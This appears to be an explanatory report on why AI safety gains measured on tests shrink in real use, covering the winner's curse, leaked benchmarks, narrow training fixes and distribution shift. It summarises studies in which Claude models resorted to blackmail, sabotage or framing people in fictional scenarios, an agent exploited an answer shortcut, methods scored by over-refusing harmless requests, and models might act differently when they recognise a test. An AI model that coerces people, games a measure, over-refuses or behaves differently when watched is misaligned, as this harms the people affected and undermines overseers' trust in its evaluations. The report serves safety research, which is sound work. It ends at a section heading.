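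Choosing among prompts produces an excess of similar size. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for instructions that would help 11 models answer mathematics and law questions. When scored on the same questions used to choose them, the best instructions beat a weighted average over all the shortlisted instructions by a mean of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and the search method. This gap overstates the winner's curse, because the winner may really be better than the average. Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing on one half of the questions and scoring on the other, which lowered the scores by 0.7 to 0.9 points. This drop is a better estimate of the effect of luck, though it may be slightly too high because choosing on fewer questions leads to worse choices.

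The size of the effect is in dispute on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants there before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck could affect a score, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

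LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference between the copies was within the margin of error. It estimates that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, and that this excess disappears as new votes come in. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena also objects that a simulation by Singh and colleagues mixed real differences between variants with noise. Large real differences (τ in the normal model) are a good reason to test many variants, and only the noise (σ) makes the winner's score misleading.

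The two sides' figures are compatible. The margins of error on the identical copies were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high. More votes reduce the noise, and the excess falls in proportion to the noise.

### Nudges in journals and in government

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) estimated how much of the drop in a public policy's effect between research and large-scale use came from selection. It covered "nudges", which are small changes in how an organization presents a choice, such as a differently worded letter. In trials published in academic journals, nudges increased the share of people who did what the organization wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points. The average increase was 1.4 points in a comparison group of 126 trials with 23 million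 participants, including every trial run by two of the largest government "nudge units" in the United States.

The effect at scale was therefore 0.16 times the published one. As percentage increases over the control groups, the effects were 33.4% in journals and 8.0% in the government trials, a ratio of 0.24.

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by trials that were too small. Suppose a nudge has a true effect of 2 points and journals publish only significantly positive estimates. If the standard error is 2 points, journals publish only estimates of at least 3.9 points, which average 5.0 points. If the standard error is 0.5 points, they publish nearly every estimate, and the average is 2.03 points.

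Seventy percent of the gap between 8.7 and 1.4 is 5.1 points. Removing it would leave a published average of about 3.6 points, still more than twice the effect at scale. Correcting for selection would therefore have made a forecast of the government results much better, but still far too high. Most of the remaining difference came from the nudges themselves, which differed, for example, in how much they relied on personal contact rather than letters.

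In the working-paper version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) also compared the government results with predictions. Most forecasters expected larger effects than the units achieved, but professionals who worked on nudges were almost perfectly calibrated. Their experience with earlier programmes may have helped.

A safety method from a published paper may have been selected in a similar way. If the paper tested the method on a few hundred prompts and would not have been published without a significant result, the reported gain is probably too large even for the setting in which the method was tested.

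### Corrections that need only evaluation data

The simplest correction for the winner's curse is to test the winner again on fresh prompts from the same source. In the example with ten versions, the winner's measured failure rate would rise, on average, from 1.9% back to 3%. A developer without fresh prompts can use half of the test to choose the winner and the other half to score it, but both the choice and the score will be noisier.

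Xu and colleagues used all the tasks for both purposes, with a method called the bootstrap. For SWE-bench Verified, they made 268 random draws from the 500 tasks, allowing repeats, and ranked the systems on that sample. They then subtracted the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the sample. They repeated this 5,000 times, averaged the differences and multiplied the average by √(268/500), because a smaller sample is noisier than the full test.

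The method was tested on half of each benchmark, with the other half used as fresh data. The top score on the first half was wrong by an average of 2.38 points across the benchmarks, and the correction reduced this error to 0.73. The method can overcorrect when the true differences between systems are about as large as the noise.

The shrinkage factor B is also easy to calculate, but it requires the results of all the methods tried, including the unsuccessful ones. Selection also inflates the measured gains when companies launch the winners of their product experiments. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that a similar shrinkage method reduced this bias more than existing methods did in tests at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

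None of these calculations can account for attempts that nobody recorded. If a paper describes one successful method and leaves out 19 that failed, readers cannot estimate τ and may not know that any selection took place. Readers will also find it hard to tell from the final scores how often researchers adapted a method to the same questions, so only new questions give a reliable check.

The corrections also fail if the test questions have leaked into the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models, not yet trained as assistants, could reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for these questions substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. A model that has memorized the whole test will do well on both halves and in every bootstrap sample, so correcting for luck will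 barely change its score.

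## Safety gains on tests unlike those trained for

A test can overstate a safety gain even when luck played no part and none of its questions leaked. When a model does badly on a test, its developer often trains it on similar situations. This may fix the model's behaviour in the situations tested but barely change it elsewhere.

### Why a narrow fix can pass for a broad one

Suppose a test gives a model control of a company's email account and an opportunity to blackmail an employee. The developer writes thousands of similar scenarios with good responses and trains the model on them. Many changes to the model would produce those responses. The model might stop coercing people in general, or only when an inbox contains a compromising secret. The examples don't favour the broader change, because both changes lead to the same responses.

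Fresh scenarios from the same source would reveal overfitting or the winner's curse, but they cannot distinguish the two changes either, because the narrow fix covers those scenarios too. A developer needs a different kind of test to detect a narrow fix.

The loss can be almost total. Suppose scenarios like those in the test make up 5% of the situations in which the model could do serious harm, and the model fails in 20% of all such situations. A narrow fix that cuts the failure rate to 1% in those scenarios alone lowers the overall rate only to 19.05%. The failure rate on the test falls twentyfold, but the retained share is 0.02. A broad fix that cut the rate to 1% everywhere would produce the same test result, but the retained share would be 1.

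### Two training sets with the same test score

Anthropic ran into this problem after finding that its Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to fix this behavior. The main test averaged results across three kinds of scenario, in which a model working on its own could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs.

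The researchers generated tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. They then produced new responses using extra instructions, such as to be open and respect established rules, and removed those instructions before training. The new responses more often explained the ethical reasons for the assistant's choice, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, about 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words), the rate fell to about 1%.

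That is a 22-fold improvement on the test. However, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on such scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out measures from an automated audit, which covers a wider range of situations.

A second training set looked much less like the test. In these "difficult advice" conversations, the user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Training on just 3 million tokens of this data also cut the test rate to about 1%. On an older version of the audit, the resulting model had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of both models trained on scenarios like the test.

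The same starting model therefore reached about the same test score in two ways but got different results on the audit. A shrinkage factor applied to the test score would give about the same forecast for both versions, so it would be wrong for at least one.

The advice data needed more than scenarios unlike the test to be effective. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The two training sets therefore differed in the quality of their responses as well as in their scenarios, and the comparison does not show how much each difference mattered.

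Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios, the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very different from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because the two models differ in many other ways.

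### Ten failures and several benchmarks for each

Using several tests should make a narrow fix harder, since one change has to do well on all of them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) on ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five AI agents spent up to 48 hours devising ways to train a small open model. After each attempt, they saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks but did not see the benchmark questions.

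Each score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closed. On a benchmark that measures the share of acceptable answers, this equals the percentage fall in the failure rate. An earlier version of the paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the best score for each failure, ranging from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), with an average of 59%. Each is the best of many attempts, about 150 or more for most failures, so the winner's curse inflates these scores somewhat.

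For each failure, Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. The researchers plot these scores without printing the values, so readers can't compare the gains exactly with those on the tuned benchmarks.

Some held-out benchmarks were also more different from the tuned ones than others. The power-seeking benchmark used unseen games from a collection that the agents were already tuning on. The benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it is processing, changed the setting to an agent using software tools. The researchers deliberately chose held-out benchmarks that tested the same underlying mechanism as the tuned ones, so they are easier to pass than a test of the model's wider behaviour.

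The researchers also used the held-out benchmarks to choose a method for further testing. They took the leading methods for each failure and picked the one with the highest held-out score. The held-out set therefore served as tuning data for those methods, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

Petri, an open-source auditing tool, provided a cleaner check because its results were not used to choose the methods. One model invents a new scenario and talks to the tested model for one, three or five turns, and a judge then rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. Models trained with the selected methods received safer ratings than the untrained models for almost every type of failure and conversation length.

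Chen and colleagues report exact audit scores for two failures, based on 100 three-turn audits of each method. On prompt injection, the best method closed 79% of the gap on the tuned benchmarks and lowered the audit score from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way to 1. On deception, the best method closed 82% of the gap on the tuned benchmarks but lowered the audit score only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way to 1. The ratio of the audit share to the benchmark share is 1.1 for prompt injection and 0.3 for deception.

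The choice of benchmarks may explain part of the difference, though two failures are too few to establish this. All three deception benchmarks were parts of one benchmark, MASK, while the prompt injection benchmarks came from two separate projects.

Other comparisons in the paper show that test scores can be a poor guide to audit scores. For deception, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 on the audit, no worse than the top-ranked method's 5.7. For prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the top one 2.1. Above the middle of the ranking, better benchmark scores brought little or no improvement in the audit. If this pattern holds generally, the ratio will fall as developers push their test scores higher. Chen and colleagues leave the question open, since small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn.

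In another experiment, the agents could try only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. For sycophancy, the best method then closed 34% of the gap on the benchmark, up from 23%, but it did worse in the audit than the earlier one and was barely better than no training. For power seeking, the best method closed 41% of the gap with or without this restriction, and the surprising method was much safer in the audit.

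The researchers also had agents tune a model on just one prompt-injection benchmark. The model closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 2.0% on a second, but on a third the gap widened by 11.9%. However, the model closed 69.4% of the gap on the held-out benchmark with software tools.

A larger version of this experiment, on jailbreaks, used three teams of eight agents, and each team had a different benchmark. A typical agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its team's benchmark. When the researchers tried each team's winning method on three benchmarks it had not seen, the average score changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had to reject many other methods because they had gained points by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

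The models in these comparisons had at most seven billion parameters, and each method used about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A large model trained for months might generalize better or worse.

### From small experiments to production

An earlier Anthropic project tried one of its agents' methods on the company's production training system. The project studied weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model provides the training labels for a stronger one, much as people might have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It measured how well a training method works rather than a fall in unwanted behaviour, but the problem of carrying a gain over to new conditions is the same.

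In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared methods for training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five days. The agents could submit answers to the test as often as they liked, so the test set had in effect become tuning data.

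The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, where the model had to judge whether a solution was correct. They could adjust settings but not the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, or 97% and 48% of its original score. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

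That last failure might have been predictable. The method relied heavily on the strong model's judgements before any training, and Wen and colleagues report that these were much weaker on code than on mathematics. A developer could have measured how good those judgements were before using the method.

In the production trial, the researchers applied a method to Claude Sonnet 4 using real training data about which replies people found helpful. The method improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it scored 0.78 on the original task, well below the best. Either way, the method had produced a large gain in the experiment that was not detectable in the trial. Wen and colleagues tried only one method and suspect that they had not found a good way to extract the model's preferences,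 so the trial doesn't show that such gains always disappear at this scale.

The project also showed that a test unlike those trained for can fail to reveal a shortcut. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak teacher. Methods that exploited such patterns also did well on the researchers' out-of-distribution tests, presumably because the patterns held there too. The researchers caught the shortcuts by examining the agents' work.

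### Rules that the training never demonstrated

Some developers try to avoid narrow fixes by teaching a model principles before they train it on examples. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on documents about its constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written with blackmail in mind.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how far this approach generalizes. They invented a world in which an AI clerk chooses crews for trading voyages using seven rules set out in a charter. They first trained models on documents that covered all seven rules, then on worked examples in which only five of the rules ever decided the answer.

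All the models learned to follow the five demonstrated rules fully, even those that had not read the documents. On the other two rules, reading the documents raised correct choices from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for the smaller Gemma 3 27B, which closed 42% and 15% of the gap to a perfect score. In a second setting, a fictional version of Python, training on examples of four rules made the models worse at following four others that they had only read about.

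A small amount of contrary data could also undo the effect. Baines and colleagues trained a model on the charter documents and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the lowest price reduced this to 13%. In conversation, both versions described and endorsed the charter about equally often, so a test consisting only of questions about the rules would not have revealed the difference.

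These settings are artificial, and the researchers ran most combinations only once. They also expect that AI companies have better methods than the public ones used in the study. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of such documents lasted through later training, so the two studies' results differ on how fragile the effect is.

### Public and new prompts for guardrail classifiers

Guardrail classifiers are models that screen requests and block harmful ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The new prompts often presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research.

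The study lists accuracy on both public and new prompts for nine of the classifiers. Accuracy was lower on the new prompts for all nine, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on public prompts, 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on new ones. The correlation between the two scores across the nine classifiers is 0.21, so a classifier's accuracy on public prompts only weakly predicts its accuracy on new ones.

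Choosing a model by its public score could even raise the error rate on new prompts. Replacing LlamaGuard-3-1B with Qwen3Guard-8B would cut the error rate on the public prompts from 39.1% to 9.0% but raise it on the new prompts from 49.0% to 66.2%. If the new prompts stand in for deployment, the retained share would be about −0.2.

Part of the drop comes from a different mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so classifiers that rarely block anything score higher on the public set. LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points, but its detection of harmful prompts hardly changed. Young's totals imply that it caught 21–22% of the harmful public prompts and 19–27% of the harmful new ones. Qwen3Guard's detection rate did fall, from about 90% to between 29% and 36%.

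The cause of the drop is less clear. Young suggests that some classifiers may have trained on the public prompts but notes that the results cannot prove this. The new prompts may also have been harder for any classifier, since their author wrote them in styles that seemed likely to succeed. Whether some of them are harmful is debatable. Many people could have innocent reasons to ask what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, as one prompt does. With only 145 new prompts, each score has a margin of error of about 8 points.

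### Is the drop steady enough to forecast?

The table lists the cases where the share of the gap closed on the tuned tests can be compared with the share closed on a different test.

| Tests used for tuning | Gap closed there | Unlike test | Gap closed there | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several prompt-injection benchmarks | 79% | Petri audit | 86% | 1.1 |
| Several deception benchmarks | 82% | Petri audit | 28% | 0.3 |
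| One prompt-injection benchmark | 71% | Held-out benchmark with tools | 69% | 1.0 |
| One prompt-injection benchmark | 71% | Second benchmark | 2% | 0.0 |
| One prompt-injection benchmark | 71% | Third benchmark | −12% | −0.2 |
| Chat preferences | 97% | Mathematics | 94% | 1.0 |
| Chat preferences | 97% | Coding | 47% | 0.5 |

The ratios have a mean and standard deviation of about 0.5 each. Using the mean as a shrinkage factor would have produced an error of at least 0.4 in five of the seven cases. Larger samples would not solve this, because the three rows for a single prompt-injection benchmark describe the same trained model, yet their ratios range from −0.2 to 1.0. The seven cases are also not a random sample of safety work, so even their mean may not apply elsewhere.

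A constant factor for training toward the test is therefore not credible on this evidence. How a developer achieved a gain is more informative than the gain's size. If the training data imitated the test, as in Anthropic's first attempt, it would be prudent to expect little of the gain to carry over until a test unlike the training data shows otherwise. A gain across benchmarks from independent sources may deserve more confidence, but this rests on a comparison of only two gains. The prompt-injection gain, measured on benchmarks from two projects, carried over fully to the audit, while the deception gain, measured on parts of a single benchmark, shrank by about two-thirds.

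Developers can measure the ratio for their own model by keeping some tests unlike those trained for out of both training and selection. The ratio on these tests may still differ from the ratio in real use. None of the five projects measured failure rates among ordinary users, and a model might recognize an audit as a test and behave differently.

Developers would also need to hold back more than one such test. In the experiment with a single prompt-injection benchmark, a developer who had held back only the benchmark with software tools would have concluded that nearly the whole gain carried over. One who had held back only the third benchmark would have concluded that the training had made the model less safe.

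## How changed inputs and changed behaviour each shrink a gain

A gain can shrink between testing and use even if the developer has not fitted, selected or trained anything to do well on the test. Users may send a different mix of requests from the one in the test, which is covariate shift. The model may also respond differently to the same request because of the product it is built into, which is conditional shift.

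### Splitting the difference into two sums

To separate the two, sort the inputs into kinds. Let p be the share of the test that a kind makes up and q its share of real use, and let r_test and r_use be the model's failure rates on that kind in each place. Then, adding up over all kinds (Σ):

rate in use − rate on test = Σ (q − p) × r_test + Σ q × (r_use − r_test)

The first sum changes the mix of inputs and keeps behaviour as it was on the test. The second keeps the mix found in use and changes the behaviour. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the same formula for prediction models in general. The order is a convention, and changing the behaviour first would give the same total but could divide it differently between the two sums.

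Suppose half the requests in a test are harmful and half ask for advice. An old model fails on 10% of the harmful requests and a new one on 2%, while both fail on 1% of the advice requests. The failure rate on the test drops from 5.5% to 1.5%, a fall of 73%. If only 5% of requests in real use are harmful and the rest ask for advice, the failure rate there drops from 1.45% to 1.05%, a fall of 28%. The retained share, calculated as the ratio of the two falls on a log scale, is 0.25.

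Nothing has gone wrong with the test in this example. The prompts could be fresh and number in the millions, and each model behaves identically in both places, so the second sum is zero. The gain shrinks because advice accounts for 9% of the old model's failures on the test but 66% of them in use, and the new model is no better at advice. The result depends heavily on how common harmful requests are:

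| Harmful share of requests in use | Old rate | New rate | Fall | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.10% | 1.90% | 79% | 1.21 |
| 50% (as on the test) | 5.50% | 1.50% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 2.80% | 1.20% | 57% | 0.65 |
| 5% | 1.45% | 1.05% | 28% | 0.25 |
| 1% | 1.09% | 1.01% | 7% | 0.06 |

Suppose that harmful requests make up 5% of use, and that long conversations weaken the new model's refusals, so it fails on 4% of these requests instead of 2%. The second sum is then 5% of 2 points, or 0.1 points. The new model's failure rate in use rises to 1.15%, which is 21% below the old model's. A much smaller change in the failure rate on a common kind of request can reduce the gain as much. If the new model still fails on 2% of harmful requests, but both models fail on 1.5% of advice requests in use instead of 1%, the new model's overall rate is again 21% below the old model's.

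### Reweighting the test to match real use

If only the mix differs, a developer can correct for it by giving each test item a weight of q/p. In the example, a harmful request gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and a request for advice gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The weighted failure rates are 1.45% and 1.05%, which match the rates in use.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends this correction for benchmarks that give every subject equal weight. In its basic model, users are more likely to land in the wide gaps between the things an AI system knows well, where errors are larger. The average squared error they meet is then twice what an equal-weight benchmark measures, so a test can also make a system look better than it is in use.

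When there are thousands of kinds of prompt, a developer has to estimate the weights. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) does this for programming tasks. It fits one statistical model to the prompts of an old benchmark and another to those of a new one, then uses both to reweight a language model's results on the old benchmark and forecast its score on the new one. The method assumes that there is no conditional shift, meaning that the prompts alone determine expected performance for a given language model and scoring rule.

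Reweighting makes the estimate noisier because the result then depends mostly on a few heavily weighted items. The usual measure of this effect is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. A thousand prompts split evenly between harmful requests and advice have an effective size of about 550 when weighted to match use. If 950 of the thousand were harmful requests, the effective size would be about 55.

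This loss can make a real gain hard to detect. With 500 prompts of each kind and independent results for the two models, the unweighted gain is 4.0 percentage points with a standard error of 0.8, which is clearly above zero. The reweighted gain is 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.6. Most of that error comes from the advice prompts, where nothing has changed. The developer would need many more advice prompts to show that the model has become safer overall.

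Near-duplicate prompts reduce the effective sample size further. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the standard correction. If prompts come in families of ten variants and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times as large, and 1,000 prompts provide as much information as about 526 independent ones.

### Kinds of input that the test lacks

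Reweighting fails when a kind of input occurs in use but not on the test, because p is zero and no weight can make up for missing results. Suppose the test covers the kinds of request that make up 60% of use, and the model fails on 1% of those. The overall failure rate in use could be anywhere from 0.6%, if the model never fails on the rest, to 40.6%, if it always does. Kaur makes the same point about a perfect score. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 independent prompts, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57% with 95% confidence, but this places no limit on its failure rate in deployment without an assumption that links the two rates.

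Test prompts can differ widely from the queries a deployed model receives. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmarks could still resemble the requests of people who want help with crimes, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

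The mix of requests also depends on the model itself. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows this with an invented example. Two models, one old and one new, each have 100 users who ask for a routine email. Both models fail 10% of the time, but the new one more often writes an excellent email, and users who receive one go on to ask for something harder. In the second round, the old model gets 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, while the new model gets 10 routine requests and 80 difficult ones. Both still fail on 10% of routine requests, but the new model fails on 30% of difficult ones and the old model on 70%. Yet the new model's overall failure rate in this round is 27.8%, compared with 16.7% for the old one.

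On the old model's mix of requests, the new model would have failed only 12.2% of the time. A developer would get this figure by reweighting a test to match last month's traffic, because last month's users were responding to the old model. Li proves that a comparison on fixed prompts and a live trial must rank two models the same way if the gain on the fixed prompts is large enough. The gain required depends on how much the new model changes the mix and how much its performance varies across kinds of prompt.

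### Why the same prompt can get a different response

The second sum covers everything that changes the model's behaviour on an input that looks the same in the records. Several parts of a product can do this:

- The system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer or a business customer, may tell the model to refuse more or to ask before acting, as OpenAI's default policy for office tasks does.
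- In a long conversation, the model responds to its own earlier replies as well as to the latest message. Li cites several studies in which performance declined over many turns because early mistakes affected later ones.
- Tools let the model act on a bad decision, and they bring in web pages and files that may contain malicious instructions.
- Memory adds facts from a user's earlier conversations, which may make a request look more or less suspicious.
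- Filters around the model can block a prompt before the model receives it, or a response before the user does.

Whether these count as covariate or conditional shift depends on what the developer records. If the record contains only the user's last message, a new system prompt causes conditional shift, because the behaviour changes on the same recorded input. If the record also contains the system prompt, the input itself is different, so the shift is covariate. A developer who records more and tests each setting that occurs in use can therefore turn some conditional shift into covariate shift, which reweighting can handle.

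A census example in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) shows how much adding a missing variable can help. The researchers trained a model on data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs. It was right for 70% of people there but only 61% in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland, so people with the same recorded details had different chances of having a job in the two states. A new model trained on the West Virginia data with education included was right for 70% of people in Maryland.

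### How much of a drop the inputs explain

Cai and colleagues designed their method for inputs with too many features to sort into kinds by hand. Behaviour can be compared only on inputs that occur in both datasets, so they train a classifier to predict which dataset each input came from and give the most weight to inputs that are hard to classify. In the example of harmful requests and advice, the resulting shared mix would contain about 12% harmful requests, compared with 50% in the test and 5% in use.

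The method then splits the drop into three parts: the effect of moving from the original inputs to the shared mix, the change in outcomes on that mix, and the effect of moving from that mix to the new inputs, including any that were rare or absent before. For a safety test, a developer could estimate the first part before release, because it requires only graded test results and a sample of ungraded traffic. The other two require graded responses from real use. OpenAI has split its own forecast errors in a related way, also after release.

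Different parts may need different remedies. When Cai and colleagues trained the employment model only on people aged 25 or under, the third part was the largest, and adding data from all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely over-represented, retraining on reweighted data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. Reducing one part can increase another. For satellite images, a popular technique for handling new inputs reduced the loss from changed inputs but increased the loss from conditional shift, and the classifier did no better overall.

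Cai and colleagues constructed the census shifts themselves, so these cases do not show how large each part usually is. Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2021) studied more directly how a gain changes between settings. In *Is it who you are or where you are?*, they analysed job-training trials in American welfare programmes, covering 69,399 participants at 59 sites. Each site had randomly assigned people to attend the programme or not, and the effect on employment two years later varied between sites. The researchers reweighted the participants so that every site had the same mix on 23 characteristics, such as past earnings and schooling.

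Reweighting barely changed the standard deviation of the true effects across sites, which went from 6.0 to 5.7 percentage points. By this measure, the mix of participants explained less than 10% of the variation. The rest came from differences between the sites, such as how they ran their programmes, or from unrecorded characteristics of participants. The estimate is rough, since the 95% interval for the 5.7 figure runs from 3.6 to 8.3 points. Reweighting also cut the median site's effective sample from 729 participants to 181, and one site's to 18.

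Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, used data from 680 psychology studies at 65 sites to predict the results at one site from those at another. Even after they adjusted for characteristics such as age, gender and education, their prediction intervals missed the actual result too often, although the teams at the different sites had tried to run identical experiments. They also found that the size of the covariate shift (the change in measured characteristics) can help predict the size of the conditional shift (the change in outcomes among people with the same measured characteristics), which they explain with the random shift model.

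In medicine, the mix of patients matters more. Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, tested 104 published models on new groups of patients in 158 checks. They measured each model's C-statistic, the probability that it predicts a higher risk for a patient who later has the event than for one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5. The median fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in the new groups.

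Part of that drop would have occurred even if every model had been valid for the new patients. If the patients in a group are all alike, no model can rank them, so a narrower mix lowers the C-statistic. To measure this effect, Gulati and colleagues calculated the C-statistic each model would have had if its predicted risks for the new patients were exactly right. This calculation uses only the predictions, not the patients' outcomes. If the actual C-statistic was lower still, the model was wrong for the new group.

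About half of the loss came from the narrower mix and half from invalid models. (The median intermediate figure, 0.68, would suggest two-thirds and one-third, but medians of different quantities need not add up.) Where the new patients closely resembled the original ones, the loss was smaller and about two-thirds of it came from the mix. For acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, almost all of the loss came from the mix. The new patients all came from clinical trials, which usually admit a narrower range of people than hospitals treat, so the mix may explain less of the loss in ordinary practice.

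The shares in these studies measure different things, so they cannot be averaged into an estimate for language models. The welfare figure concerns variation in a programme's effect, which is more like a safety gain than a single model's accuracy is. It suggests that forecasters should not assume that matching the test to real traffic removes most of the uncertainty.

### The argument that tests of a model are not enough

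Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that conditional shift is a logical problem as well as a measurement problem. They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the scaffolding around it (such as prompts, memory and tools) and C is the context, including the users, their tasks and any human oversight. Testing M alone cannot determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

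Their main example is a pair of medical assistants built on the same model. When asked about a drug interaction, one answers immediately, while the other is instructed to ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies first. Testing only the underlying model gives both products the same score, even though the difference in their behaviour matters for safety.

Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models the same 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four system prompts. Two raters, who did not know which prompt was used, scored the 180 transcripts from 0 to 2 on how well each response helped the user check it. On the 12 questions that left out important details, a prompt asking for such help raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 with every prompt. Llama 4 Scout averaged 1.25 with the plain prompt and 0.50 with the one asking for help,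 though its differences were not statistically significant.

This result complicates any forecast that uses one shrinkage factor for a change of system prompt, because the prompt's effect depends on the model. A correction learned from one model could be wrong for its successor.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also reviewed 16 benchmarks and found that none scored whether a model helps users check its answers. They respond to four objections:

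- Only tests of the model are cheap and comparable enough to use widely. They reply that comparability is no substitute for measuring the right thing, and propose testing models within a few standard sets of scaffolding.
- Companies already monitor their products in use. The reply is that clicks and completed tasks show whether a product serves the company, not whether users can check its answers. They would like to standardize what companies do.
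- The original review covered too few benchmarks. They added five more, which showed the same pattern.
- The scoring scheme comes from research on human–computer interaction and favours its concerns. They accept that it is not neutral, and say that other schemes would complement it.

The logical argument is sound, but it rules out less than the title may suggest. A forecast only needs the test to give some information about behaviour in use, not to determine it. If a company's scaffolding and users change little from one release to the next, the test score could predict the rate in use well even though f is unknown. The 180 transcripts do not show whether this happens, because the researchers chose system prompts meant to change the behaviour they were scoring and measured neither harm nor real use.

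Another of their rules is harder to defend. They say that evidence from one level, such as single responses, gives only an "upper bound" for claims about a higher level, such as deployment. If this means that a product can be no safer than its model, their own experiment is evidence against it, because the right system prompt raised Claude's score almost fivefold. Filters can also make a product safer than its model. The second sum could therefore be positive or negative, and its size is also uncertain.

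Developers can reduce that uncertainty by testing the model with the product's system prompts, tools and filters. The test then includes S but leaves out much of C, because a written prompt does not reproduce how people respond when the model refuses them or makes a mistake.

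## When a change of distribution can be treated as random

Before release, a developer usually can't say exactly how real use will differ from a test. They may still be able to make a forecast if the change consists of many small, random differences. Sampling error also arises from random differences, and statisticians can calculate its typical size without knowing which ones occurred. The random shift model applies the same reasoning to a change of distribution. It provides the strongest case for extending shrinkage from held-out data to deployment.

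### Random weights on many small regions

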